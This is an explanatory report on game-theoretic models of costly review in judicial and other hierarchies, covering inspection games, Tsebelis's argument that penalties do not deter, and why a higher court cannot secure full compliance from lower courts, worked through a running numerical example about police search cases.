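# Costly review as a limit on compliance under the threat of reversal

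## Review, reversal and compliance: the terms and the running example

Many organisations let one person make a decision and give another the power to overturn it. An agency head can reopen a ruling by her staff, and a higher court can rehear a case that a lower court has decided. Economists and political scientists call the party who decides first the *agent* and the party who can overturn the decision the *principal*. The agent knows more about the case and may want a different outcome than the principal does. She can learn what he knows, but examining a case takes time and money. She therefore examines few decisions and relies on the threat of examination to deter violations in the rest. The threat secures only partial compliance, because some violations do her too little harm to justify an examination, and an agent who cares enough about those cases will take the risk.

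Political scientists have developed this reasoning in detail for courts, usually with a dispute over a police search as the example.

### A police search and two courts

Suppose the police stop a car, search it and find drugs. The defendant asks a lower court to exclude the drugs from the trial, arguing that the search was unreasonable and therefore unlawful under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The court hears the testimony and rules. Researchers who study courts call the ruling conservative if it upholds the search and admits the evidence, and liberal if it holds the search unlawful and excludes the evidence. The losing side may then ask a higher court to review the case. Here the lower court is the agent and the higher court is the principal.

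Cameron, Segal and Songer (2000), in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, model this dispute. Some facts are clear from a glance at the papers, such as whether the police searched a car or a home and whether they had a warrant. Establishing whether they had "probable cause" for the search takes a careful reading of evidence and testimony. The lower court has already done that reading when the higher court, which has not, must decide whether to take the case.

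*Review* is an examination that reveals these hidden facts to the principal and lets her correct the decision. A *reversal* occurs when she replaces the agent's ruling with her own. If she agrees with him, the ruling stands and she has spent resources on a review that changed nothing. This happens fairly often. By Cameron and colleagues' count, the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger (1969 to 1986) affirmed the lower court in 23.3 per cent of its search-and-seizure cases, though the justices take some cases in order to affirm a ruling and make it binding nationwide.

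*Compliance* means deciding a case as the principal would if she knew its facts, and a *violation* means deciding it any other way. The decision she would make may differ from the just result or even the best reading of the law. It may also differ from what she expected before learning the facts. For example, a lower court that excludes evidence from a search the higher court expected to be lawful still complies if the higher court would also have excluded it after hearing the testimony.

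A real dispute of this kind reached the US Supreme Court in 2026. A police officer in Washington pulled up behind a car that was backing out of a parking space with a rear door open, ordered the driver to put his hands up, and drew his weapon. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that the officer lacked reasonable suspicion for the stop. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on April 20 in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* It did so in a brief, unsigned summary opinion, as the *Harvard Undergraduate Law Review* recounts in *The Court's Summary Reversal in D.C. v. R.W.*, so the case illustrates reversal better than review.

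Federal judges in the United States hold their posts for life, and a higher court cannot fire them, promote them or cut their pay. Cameron and colleagues find that reversal still gives the higher court two sources of control. Judges care how cases come out, and a reversal takes away the outcome the lower court wanted. They also care about their standing among other judges, and frequent reversals bring the derision of colleagues. The *penalty*, written *e*, covers only this harm to standing, which the agent suffers in addition to losing the outcome.

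### Why review is scarce

The *review cost*, written *k*, is the time and money that one review takes, plus the alternatives the reviewer forgoes to do it. For a court with a full calendar, the forgone alternatives matter most, since the weeks spent on one search case could have gone to another case.

The US Supreme Court shows how tight this constraint can be. A party who wants the justices to hear a case files a petition for certiorari, which the justices are almost entirely free to refuse. They hear fewer than 70 cases a term out of thousands of petitions, according to Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni in *Reviewing fast or slow* (2025). The Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025) lists 3,856 filings and 73 argued cases for the 2024 term, or about one argued case for every 53 filings. The justices decided 64 of those cases in 56 signed opinions. In the term that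 ended in June 2026 they heard 59 cases, according to Bomboy in *The Supreme Court in Review* (2026). The pool of decisions they might review is much larger than the number of petitions, since the regional federal courts of appeals alone received 41,824 filings in the 2025 fiscal year.

The Supreme Court is no more likely to review search cases than other cases. Cameron and colleagues drew a random sample of more than 1,100 published search-and-seizure decisions by the federal courts of appeals between 1961 and 1990. The Court had reviewed 18 of them.

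The Supreme Court does not use even these few reviews only to police the lower courts. Under *Part III. Jurisdiction on Writ of Certiorari* of its rules, it rarely grants a petition that claims only that a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a properly stated rule. The justices spend much of their effort settling what the law is. In *Chatrie v. United States*, another case from the 2025 term, they held that the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location history from Google. They were setting a new rule there rather than correcting a disobedient court. The models assume the law is already settled and cover only whether the lower court follows it, so the Supreme Court serves as an illustration of them but fits less well as a literal case.

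### Correction and deterrence

Review lets the principal correct a wrong decision after the agent has ruled. The prospect of review also gives the agent a reason, before he rules, to decide as the principal wants. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec distinguish these as the *ex post* and *ex ante* effects of review in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014).

With 18 reviews in more than 1,100 decisions, correction alone can do very little. Deterrence can affect more decisions, because a lower court that fears reversal may change its ruling in many cases that are never reviewed. The record doesn't show whether the court ruled out of fear or conviction, so a count of reversals leaves out the rulings that the threat prevented.

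The two purposes of review, deterring the agent and correcting his rulings, are in tension. By the time the principal decides whether to review a ruling, the agent has already made it, so she can correct it but can no longer deter him from making it. Unless she can commit in advance to a review policy, she will let the ruling stand whenever review costs more than the correction is worth. The agent knows this, so the threat of review deters him only to the extent that he expects her to find review worthwhile in a given case.

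### The running example

To make the problem easier to follow, this report uses one set of numbers throughout, taken from a figure by Beim and colleagues.

Each case is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and every point is equally likely. The position measures how intrusive the search was. Hirsch and colleagues offer a picture of the two ends: at the low end the police briefly stop someone in the street to ask a question, and at the high end they break down a door in the middle of the night without a warrant. Each court has a threshold. Above it the court prefers the liberal ruling, which excludes the evidence, and below it the conservative one. The agent's threshold is 0, so he would like to exclude the evidence in every case. The principal's is 0.8. The two therefore disagree about every case between 0 and 0.8, which is four cases in five, and agree about the rest. (Beim and colleagues allow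 the line to end at any point from 1 upwards; the example fixes the end at 1.)

A party's *stake* in a case is how much it gains from having the case decided its way rather than the other way. In the example, the stake equals the distance from the case to the party's own threshold. A judge considers a case near her threshold a close call and hardly minds losing it, but she sees the wrong outcome in a case far from her threshold as a plain error.

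| Position of the case | Agent prefers | Agent's stake | Principal prefers | Principal's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | liberal | 0.1 | conservative | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | liberal | 0.4 | conservative | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | liberal | 0.7 | conservative | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | liberal | 0.9 | liberal | 0.1 |

Between 0 and 0.8, the further up the line a disputed case lies, the more the agent wants to win it and the less the principal minds if he does.

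The penalty *e* is 0.8, on the same scale as the stakes. The review cost *k* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its highest possible value, *K*, is 1. The principal knows her cost when she decides whether to review. The agent does not know it when he rules, much as a lower court cannot tell how crowded the justices' calendar will be or how much they will care about the case. If a review is worth 0.3 to the principal, she reviews whenever her cost is below 0.3, so the agent faces a 30 per cent chance of review.

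The principal sees only the ruling until she reviews the case. A conservative ruling doesn't concern her, because this agent leans liberal and she would uphold any search that he upholds. Only liberal rulings are suspect, and she cannot tell from the ruling alone whether the case lies at 0.1 or 0.9.

Each side's best choice depends on what the other does, so the models are solved by finding an *equilibrium*. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own conduct, and the principal's beliefs about a case after she sees the ruling are consistent with how the agent actually behaves.

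If the agent disregards the principal and rules liberally in every case, four in five of his rulings are violations. Her average stake in those is 0.4, so a review is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to her, and she reviews 32 per cent of the time. In a case at 0.3, ruling liberally gives him a 68 per cent chance of keeping an outcome worth 0.3 to him and a 32 per cent chance of incurring the penalty of 0.8. (He also loses the outcome if he is reversed, but he would have given it up anyway by complying.) His expected gain is 0.68 × 0.3 − 0.32 × 0.8, or about −0.05. He would do better to comply in that case, so ruling liberally in every case is not an equilibrium.

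In a case at 0.6, the same calculation gives about +0.15, so he would defy her. The risk is the same for every disputed case, because she cannot tell one liberal ruling from another, but his stake grows as cases move up the line. He therefore complies up to some point, the *compliance cutpoint*, and commits violations from there to 0.8. With a review rate of 32 per cent, the cutpoint is about 0.38; under full compliance it would be 0.8. The agent weighs each case separately, and the cutpoint describes the resulting pattern, not a policy he chooses.

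The values 0.38 and 32 per cent also do not form an equilibrium. Once the agent complies in the cases that matter most to the principal, a liberal ruling is less likely to hide a serious violation. The principal then gains less from a review and reviews less often, which gives the agent reason to take more risks. In equilibrium, his cutpoint and her review rate are each the best response to the other.

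### From tax audits to courts

Hirsch and colleagues trace the idea to work on auditing, which predates its use for courts. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde published one of the earliest formal theories of the tax audit in 1986. In that theory, a taxpayer knows his own income, the tax authority can discover it at a cost, and the threat of an audit can deter him from cheating. From 1989 on, Banks and others applied the same structure to legislatures and presidents who oversee government agencies.

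Cameron and colleagues (2000) applied the idea of auditing to the Supreme Court's choice of cases. Their model differs importantly from the running example in that each court's loss from a wrong decision is the same whether the case was a close call or a flagrant error. Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, accounted for the rule that four of the nine justices suffice to take a case, and argued that even a court free to choose its cases "only goes so far in inducing compliance". Kastellec (2007) split the lower court into a majority and a possible dissenter, and found that the threat of a dissent could sometimes produce full compliance.

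Beim and colleagues built on that model in 2014 by letting the stakes grow with distance and hiding the review cost from the lower court. Under those assumptions, full compliance was no longer attainable. In all of these court models, the higher court had to conduct a costly review before it could reverse a ruling. Hirsch and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2025 and allowed the higher court to reverse based on the ruling alone.

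## When a threat to review is believed: the inspection game

A threat to review is *credible* if the principal would still want to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose a higher court announces that it will review every ruling that excludes evidence. If the lower court believes this and starts to comply in every case, the higher court will find nothing to correct and will soon want to stop reviewing. A lower court that foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement.

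The threat is therefore credible only while some violations remain for a review to find. Game theorists study this problem with a small model called the *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces work on these games to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### The payoffs

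The inspection game leaves out the line of cases from the running example and treats all decisions as alike. The agent either complies or commits a violation, and, as before, the principal can't tell which without a review.

If a violation stands, the agent gains *b* and the principal loses *h*. If she reviews a violation, she reverses it, so she bears the review cost *k* but avoids losing *h*. The agent then gains nothing and suffers the penalty *e*. If he complied, a review changes nothing, and she still bears *k*.

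| | Principal reviews | Principal does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −*e*, principal −*k* | agent *b*, principal −*h* |
| Agent complies | agent 0, principal −*k* | agent 0, principal 0 |

Take the case where *k* is smaller than *h*, so that correcting a known violation is worth the cost. An equilibrium is *pure* if each side makes the same choice every time. To see whether this game has one, try each of the four cells:

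- If the agent violates and the principal reviews, he would do better to comply.
- If he complies and she reviews, she would do better to save the cost.
- If he complies and she doesn't review, he would do better to violate.
- If he violates and she doesn't review, she would do better to start reviewing, which leads back to the first cell.

In every cell one side wants to change its choice, so there is no pure equilibrium. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities the other side can't exploit.

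### Solving for the two rates

Let *v* be the share of decisions that are violations. If the principal reviews a decision she pays *k* for certain. If she lets it stand she loses *h* with probability *v*, for an expected loss of *vh*. When *vh* is larger than *k* she wants to review everything, and when it is smaller she wants to review nothing. She is willing to review some decisions and skip others only if the two are equal, which requires

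*v* = *k*/*h*.

Now let *r* be the share of decisions that she reviews. A violation brings the agent *b* with probability 1 − *r* and costs him *e* with probability *r*, while compliance brings him zero. He is willing to do some of each only if (1 − *r*)*b* − *re* = 0, which gives

*r* = *b*/(*b* + *e*).

Suppose *h* is 10, *k* is 2, *b* is 4 and *e* is 6 (these numbers are separate from those of the running example). The agent then violates in 2/10, or 20 per cent, of decisions, and the principal reviews 4/10, or 40 per cent. At that review rate, a violation is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 to the agent, the same as compliance. The principal loses an average of 2 per decision whether she reviews or not.

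If the penalty doubled to 12 and she still reviewed 40 per cent of decisions, a violation would be worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 12 = −2.4 to the agent, so he would stop. She would then find no violations and would review less, until violations became worthwhile again. The new equilibrium review rate is 4/16, or 25 per cent. The violation rate is still 20 per cent, because neither *k* nor *h* has changed.

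The result is different if *k* is larger than *h*. Suppose a review costs 12. Even if the principal knew that a decision was a violation, she would let it stand, because she would lose 10 from the violation but 12 from reviewing it. She therefore never reviews, and the agent, who knows this, always violates. This equilibrium is pure, and raising the penalty, even to 1,000, doesn't change it, because the agent knows there will be no review.

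### Tsebelis on penalties

The formula for the violation rate includes neither the agent's gain *b* nor his penalty *e*. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this result to attack the usual theory of deterrence. His example is a game between the police and drivers tempted to speed. He assumes that the police prefer to enforce the law when people break it and to save the effort when people don't, which makes the threat of enforcement credible in the sense above. In equilibrium, a heavier fine makes the police enforce the law less often, and drivers speed as often as before. He put the claim more bluntly in the title of a second article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

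Tsebelis was attacking a theory that goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work of 1968. In that theory, a would-be offender weighs his gain against the punishment and his chance of getting caught, so a heavier punishment should mean less crime. Tsebelis objects that this treats the police like the weather. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because his decision doesn't affect it. The police, however, respond to how much speeding there is. Tsebelis calls the mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

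One objection is that a single driver's decision to speed doesn't change the number of patrols, so each driver can treat the level of policing as fixed. Tsebelis accepts that the basic game treats the public as a single player. But he argues that the equilibrium doesn't require drivers to think strategically, because the rates of speeding and patrolling end up the same if each driver does whatever has worked out better so far and the police respond to the total amount of speeding.

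He finds that rewards fail for the same reason as penalties. Suppose the agent in the example received 2 for every decision in which he complied, with the penalty back at 6. The review rate would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, but the violation rate would stay at 20 per cent. Reducing violations requires changing the principal's incentives. If a review cost her 1 instead of 2, the violation rate would fall to 10 per cent.

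Tsebelis applies the argument to regulators and firms, and to superiors and subordinates in any hierarchy. He suggests that a superior who can set the penalties will raise them to save on monitoring, even though her subordinates will behave no better. But in the inspection game, this saving doesn't leave the principal better off. With the penalty at 6, she spends 0.8 per decision on reviews and loses 1.2 from the violations she misses. With the penalty at 12, she spends only 0.5 on reviews but loses 1.5 because more violations stand, so the total is still 2. A heavier penalty would help only someone who pays for the reviews without bearing the full harm of the violations, such as a legislature that cares mainly about the police budget.

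As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who concluded that the research of the time had not firmly established that penalties deter crime. This evidence is weak, as Tsebelis partly concedes by calling it indirect. Studies that find no clear effect may have missed a real one, particularly since governments often toughen penalties when crime is rising. Experimenters have since run the game in laboratories, where they can change the penalty and hold everything else fixed.

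### Who moves first

The claim drew replies for several years. In one exchange (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco wanted a game that the same players repeat, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players were too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's main criticism of policy analysis had "weathered the storm of commentaries".

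Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named the result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and showed that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. In the example, suppose the principal can commit to reviewing 30 per cent of decisions, whatever the agent does. With a penalty of 6, a violation is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 to the agent, so he violates every time. With a penalty of 12, it is worth −0.8, so he always complies. Once the review rate is fixed, the agent is right to take it as given, and the penalty matters as much as Becker thought.

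Tsebelis argued in 1989 that moving first would make no difference. If the police chose an inspection rate above the equilibrium one, the public would stop offending, and the police would then want to cut back. This argument assumes that the police are free to cut back, which a binding first move would prevent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the principal can commit herself, and the order of moves matters less than it first appears.

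The order matters even less when the agent goes first, as a lower court always does. The higher court sees a ruling but can't tell whether the ruling is a violation, so its position is the same as if both courts had chosen at once. If it could see violations directly, it would review only those, and the lower court would never commit one (so long as *k* is below *h*). Tsebelis extends his result to economic sanctions, where one country breaks a rule and another then decides whether to punish it. This seems wrong for violations that everyone can see. A country that is sure it will be punished, and would lose more from the punishment than it gains from the violation, should comply.

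Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, made a related objection. He read Tsebelis as saying that the police, pursuing their own goals, undo what the legislature enacted, and he argued that they could do this only if nobody supervised them. The objection has some force against the police example, since a legislature or a mayor can insist that patrols continue after crime has fallen. It is much weaker for a supreme court, because no superior can make the court take cases it would rather refuse.

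### More than two choices

In the basic game a driver either speeds or doesn't. Tsebelis also considered criminals who can choose among several crimes and police who can divide their effort among them. He argued that if such a game has no pure equilibrium, a change in one player's payoffs has one of two effects. Either that player keeps the same mixture and the opponent's mixture changes, or that player switches to mixing a different set of options. The second effect is a concession, since a criminal who drops one crime because the penalty rose has been deterred from it. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) reported the original result again in two other models, one with multiple strategies and one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs.

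Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that even when both sides move at once, the proposition holds only if the choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. Rewards illustrate the second condition. A reward of 2 for compliance left violations at 20 per cent, but a reward of 5 would exceed the 4 that the agent can gain from a violation, so he would comply even if nobody ever reviewed him. A penalty has no such threshold in the two-by-two game, because an agent who is sure that there will be no review will still want to violate, however large the penalty is.

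The first condition matters more for courts. The lower court in the running example can pick the cases in which it complies, so it has many more options than simply obeying or violating. In models where the stakes differ from case to case, heavier penalties can raise compliance.

Economists have also built richer games that incorporate Tsebelis's point about strategic opponents. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models a police officer who divides a budget between patrolling and investigating, with both officers and thieves choosing their locations at random. The equilibrium determines the chances of arrest and conviction, which an older model would have assumed. The paper presents this partly as an answer to Tsebelis's criticism of economists.

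### Do people mix at exactly the right rate?

A mixed equilibrium is a strange prediction about behaviour because the agent's own payoffs give him no reason to prefer the predicted rate of violation. At a review rate of 40 per cent, he does equally well by violating always, never or one time in five. The equilibrium requires one in five because any other rate would lead the principal to change her review rate.

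One defence of the mixed equilibrium is that nobody needs to randomise deliberately. Tsebelis draws on a 1973 result by the game theorist John Harsanyi. Suppose that police officers differ slightly in how much they mind enforcing the law, that drivers differ slightly in how much they like to speed, and that nobody knows exactly whom they are facing. Each person then has a definite best choice, and the overall frequencies of enforcement and speeding approach those of the mixed equilibrium as the differences shrink.

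But if the differences don't shrink, penalties can matter again. Suppose the review cost, still 2 on average, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and only the principal knows it. With a penalty of 6, the agent is indifferent only if the principal reviews 40 per cent of the time, so she must review whenever her cost is below 1.8. A review is worth 1.8 to her only if the violation rate is 18 per cent. With a penalty of 12, she needs to review only 25 per cent of the time, or when her cost is below 1.5, and the violation rate falls to 15 per cent. If the cost varied only between 1.9 and 2.1, the same change in the penalty would lower violations from 19.8 to 19.5 per cent. Tsebelis's result, which is exact when the review cost is fixed and known, is a poor guide when the cost varies a lot.

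The other defence is gradual learning, with each side moving towards whatever has recently paid better. This need not settle at the equilibrium rates. Violations may rise until the principal reviews more, then fall until she reviews less, and this cycle may repeat indefinitely. The outcome also depends on whether both sides are equally short-sighted. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a single inspector who plans far ahead and a population of would-be criminals who don't. The inspector then has to plan inspections over time, taking into account how today's inspections will affect tomorrow's crime.

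## The argument that full compliance is out of reach

The inspection game treats all violations as equally harmful, but in the running example the principal loses 0.7 if a violation at 0.1 stands and only 0.05 if a violation at 0.75 does. She may let a violation stand even when she is certain of it, because she would lose more by correcting it than by leaving it.

The argument that she can't obtain full compliance has four premises:

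1. The principal can reverse a ruling only after a review, and every review costs her something.
2. She decides whether to review after the agent has ruled, and she reviews only if the correction she expects is worth the cost at that moment.
3. The penalty for a reversal is finite.
4. In some disputed cases, her stake is smaller than a review may cost.

The conclusion is that no equilibrium has full compliance. (In a disputed case the two sides want different outcomes, so the agent always has something to gain from a violation.)

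The premise that reversal requires a costly review is the easiest to doubt. Hirsch and colleagues point out that in earlier court models, a single costly review both gives the higher court the power to reverse and reveals the facts. That fits the Supreme Court's ordinary docket, but in most organisations a boss can reject a subordinate's proposal without looking into it.

The premise about timing rules out binding promises to review. The penalty has to be finite because an agent facing an unlimited loss would comply if there were even the slightest chance of review.

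Cameron and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court largely abandons areas of law that are technically demanding and of little interest to the justices, where the stakes are smaller than the cost of review. Their example is admiralty law, which was once a substantial part of the Court's caseload but rarely came before it in the fifty years before they wrote. They don't test this explanation against other possible causes of the decline.

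Two easily confused reasons support the conclusion. The first is that some violations are too small to be worth a review, even if the principal knows about them. The second, familiar from the inspection game, is that a principal who reviewed an agent that always complied would find nothing. Better information would solve only the second problem, because a principal who can see each violation doesn't have to look for one.

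### Violations too small to review

The simplest proof assumes that the principal knows the facts of every case and that the review cost *k* is fixed and known to both sides. She must still hear a case before she can reverse the ruling, so a review gives her only the power to reverse.

In the running example, she loses 0.8 − *x* if a violation at position *x* stands. She reviews it only if that loss is larger than *k*, so only if *x* is below 0.8 − *k*. If *k* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.7. Below 0.7 she is certain to reverse a violation. The agent would lose the outcome anyway and also suffer the penalty, so he complies. Between 0.7 and 0.8 she would lose 0.1 by reviewing and recover less than that, so she lets the ruling stand. Because the agent knows she won't review rulings in this range, he rules as he likes there.

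His compliance cutpoint is therefore 0.8 − *k*. The penalty doesn't appear in this formula, and raising it from 0.8 to 800 wouldn't change the cutpoint, because he never incurs it for the violations he commits. A lower review cost would narrow the gap between the cutpoint and 0.8, but some gap remains as long as *k* is above zero. If *k* were 0.8 or more, she would never review.

The proof depends on close cases, in which the principal loses little from a wrong ruling. Suppose instead that she lost at least 0.2 from every wrong ruling. With a review cost of 0.1, she would gain by correcting every violation she knew about, so the agent would comply in every case where she would know of a violation.

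### An agent who leaves nothing to find

Cameron and colleagues assume stakes of this kind. In their model, every wrong decision lowers each court's utility by 1, and a review lowers the higher court's utility by a fixed amount less than 1. If the higher court knew all the facts, it would review every violation, so the lower court would always comply. Compliance is incomplete in their model only because some of the facts are hidden from the higher court.

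They treat the intrusiveness of a search as the sum of a part that both courts see and a part that only the lower court sees. The hidden part can raise or lower the total by any amount. So whatever the visible facts are, a ruling that excludes the evidence might be correct by the higher court's own standard.

The two formulas of the inspection game apply here, with *b* and *h* both set to 1. In a disputed case, the lower court wants to exclude evidence that the higher court would admit. The lower court is indifferent when the chance of review is 1/(1 + *e*), and the higher court is indifferent when the probability that an exclusion is a violation equals *k*. Full compliance would make that probability zero, so the higher court would stop reviewing.

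How far the lower court can depart from the higher court's wishes depends on the visible facts. Cameron and colleagues give an example in which the lower court's threshold is 0, the higher court's is 1, and both *k* and *e* are one half. The hidden part follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the higher court reviews exclusions at all, it reviews two thirds of them. If the visible facts put the search at 0.3, the lower court excludes the evidence in about 64 per cent of the disputed cases. At 0.2, an exclusion looks more suspicious, and the figure falls to 58 per cent. For a search that looks very mild, at −1, it is about 17 per cent.

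The higher court stops reviewing at about 0.69. Beyond that point, an exclusion is more likely than not to be correct, even if the lower court excludes the evidence in every disputed case. The lower court can then safely exclude it every time.

*The Judicial Hierarchy* (Kastellec 2017), a survey of research on how courts oversee one another, describes the result in terms of private information, which lets the lower court get away with violations where it would otherwise have complied. But private information protects the lower court only if some of its exclusions are correct. Suppose the higher court wanted the evidence admitted in every case. Any exclusion would then be an obvious violation, and the higher court would review it. The lower court would therefore comply fully, and the threat would remain credible even though the higher court never reviewed a case.

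### Rulings against the agent's known bias

In this model, the higher court reviews only exclusions. When a liberal-leaning lower court upholds a search, the higher court never reviews the ruling, whatever the visible facts.

The lower court could have two motives for such a ruling. It may believe that the search was lawful, in which case the higher court, which tolerates more intrusive searches, would agree. Or it may believe that the search was unlawful and uphold it only to avoid a reversal. That makes sense only if the higher court would have reversed an exclusion, which means that the higher court wants the search upheld. Under either motive the higher court agrees with the ruling, so a review would cost *k* without changing the outcome.

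Cameron and colleagues call this the "Nixon goes to China" proposition. Nixon was known for his hostility to communism, so when he opened relations with Beijing, Americans could infer that the change of policy was justified. The proposition resembles Calvert's 1985 work on the value of advice from a biased source. It also applies in the opposite direction, so a higher court has no reason to review a more conservative lower court's decision to exclude evidence.

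The principal has to know which way the agent leans and be sure that he never rules against both his own wishes and hers. Hirsch and colleagues show that she can't be sure of this if she can reverse without a review, because the agent may then pander to her expectations. Where the proposition holds, she can avoid wasting reviews on conservative rulings, but it doesn't help her with the liberal ones, where this agent commits all his violations.

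### Small stakes and hidden facts together

In the running example, the principal has small stakes in some cases and also can't see the facts. Keep the review cost fixed at 0.1 for the moment, and suppose that the agent complies up to some cutpoint *c*. His liberal rulings then come from cases between *c* and 1. The share of them that are violations is (0.8 − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the principal's average stake in those is (0.8 − *c*)/2. Multiplying the two gives the value to her of reviewing a liberal ruling:

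(0.8 − *c*)²/(2(1 − *c*)).

A review is worth its cost of 0.1 when *c* is about 0.48. If the agent complied any further, a review would be worth less than its cost and she would stop reviewing. If he complied any less, she would review every liberal ruling and he would want to comply more. In equilibrium, his cutpoint is therefore about 0.48, and she reviews about 37 per cent of liberal rulings, which makes him indifferent at that cutpoint.

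| Review cost fixed at 0.1 | Principal knows the facts | Principal sees only the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation costs her the same, and more than 0.1 | full compliance | partial compliance |
| The harm falls to zero at her threshold, as in the running example | compliance up to 0.7 | compliance up to about 0.48 |

The violations between 0.7 and 0.8 occur because the stakes are small. Those between 0.48 and 0.7 are worth reviewing, and the agent gets away with many of them only because the reviewer can't tell them from correct rulings.

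### When the agent cannot predict the review cost

With a fixed review cost and known facts, the agent can tell which violations the principal will correct, so he never commits those. In the running example, which follows Beim and colleagues, the cost is random and the agent doesn't know it when he rules, so he has to guess which violations the principal will correct.

Let *q* be the chance that she reviews a liberal ruling and *L* the agent's own threshold. A violation at *x* wins him an outcome worth *x* − *L* with probability 1 − *q*, and brings the penalty *e* with probability *q*. His expected gain is (1 − *q*)(*x* − *L*) − *qe*, which is positive when *x* is greater than

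*L* + *e* · *q*/(1 − *q*).

He complies up to this point and violates beyond it. In the running example *L* is 0 and *e* is 0.8, so a review rate of 20 per cent makes him comply up to 0.2. For him to comply all the way to 0.8, she would have to review half of his liberal rulings. But if he complied that far, she would gain nothing by reviewing them.

Beim and colleagues solve this model under two assumptions about what the principal knows.

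**She knows the facts.** A review of a violation at *x* is worth 0.8 − *x* to her. Her cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that she reviews is also 0.8 − *x*. Putting this chance into the formula for the agent's cutpoint gives

*c* = 0.8(0.8 − *c*)/(0.2 + *c*), which simplifies to *c*² + *c* − 0.64 = 0.

The positive solution is about 0.443. At that point the chance of review is about 0.357, so a violation gives the agent a 0.643 chance of winning 0.443 and a 0.357 chance of losing 0.8. The expected gain and expected loss are both about 0.285, which confirms the solution.

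**She knows only the ruling.** The chance of review is the same for every liberal ruling and equals the value of a review derived above, (0.8 − *c*)²/(2(1 − *c*)). The cutpoint *c* is about 0.22. At that cutpoint, a review is worth 0.58²/1.56, or about 0.216, so the chance of review is 21.6 per cent. The agent then complies up to 0.8 × 0.216/0.784, which is again about 0.22.

Letting each side respond to the other in turn gives the same answer. If the agent complies up to 0.38, a review is worth only 0.14, and at a review rate of 14 per cent he would comply only up to 0.13. A review would then be worth 0.26, and he would comply up to 0.28. The swings get smaller, and his compliance threshold settles at 0.22.

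Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, in *Supporting Information for “Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy”*, prove that each version has exactly one cutpoint, which lies strictly between the two courts' thresholds. The more compliance the principal expects, the less she reviews, and the less she reviews, the less the agent wants to comply. He wants to comply in some disputed cases if she expects no compliance in them, but in none if she expects full compliance. The cutpoint she expects and the one he prefers therefore match at only one point between the thresholds.

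The proof requires that a review always cost the principal something, but it doesn't require costs or cases to be evenly spread. If a review cost her nothing three times in ten, she could review 30 per cent of liberal rulings even if she expected to find no violations. In the running example, this would be enough for full compliance if the penalty were above about 1.9.

### What each side risks at 0.3 and 0.6

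Two cases from the running example show how the principal's knowledge changes the gamble.

| | Case at 0.3 | Case at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stake | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Principal's stake | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of review if she knows the facts | 50% | 20% |
| Agent's expected gain from a violation | −0.25 | +0.32 |
| Chance of review if she sees only the ruling | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Agent's expected gain from a violation | +0.06 | +0.30 |

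At 0.3, whether the agent complies depends on what the principal knows. If she knows the facts, he faces an even chance of losing 0.8 for an outcome worth 0.3, so he complies. If she sees only the ruling, the risk is low enough that he defies her. She would be willing to review at a cost of up to 0.5 to correct this violation, but she can't distinguish it from the many liberal rulings that are harmless or nearly so, so she reviews only when her cost is below 0.216.

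At 0.6 the agent defies her whether she knows the facts or sees only the ruling. Even when she knows the ruling is a violation, she lets it stand four times in five, because a review would usually cost more than the 0.2 she would recover. She reviews slightly more often when she sees only the ruling, because for all she knows the case is a much worse violation.

Beim and colleagues show that the principal can't obtain more compliance by knowing less. The case at the cutpoint is the most serious violation that the agent still commits. When she can't tell it from his other liberal rulings, which matter less to her, she values a review less than she would if she knew the facts. She is therefore most likely to review that case when she is fully informed, so the cutpoint of 0.443 is the *compliance limit* for the example. An informant such as a dissenting judge can raise compliance from 0.22 towards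 0.443, but not beyond it.

### How large the shortfall is

At the compliance limit, the agent still violates in every case between 0.443 and 0.8, or about 45 per cent of the disputed range. If the principal sees only the ruling, that share rises to about 73 per cent.

These percentages overstate the harm to her, because the agent complies in the cases she cares about most. Weighted by her stakes, his violations at the compliance limit make up only about 20 per cent of what she could lose in disputed cases, or about 53 per cent when she sees only the ruling. Her actual losses are smaller because she reviews and reverses some of these rulings, though she bears the cost of the reviews.

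The percentages also depend on the numbers chosen for the example, in which the two courts disagree about four cases in five. Kastellec reports that empirical studies generally find widespread compliance by lower courts, even though the Supreme Court reviews few of their decisions. This is consistent with the argument, which implies that compliance is less than full but doesn't establish how much less. Violations might be very rare if the higher court's review cost is small or if it rarely disagrees with the courts below.

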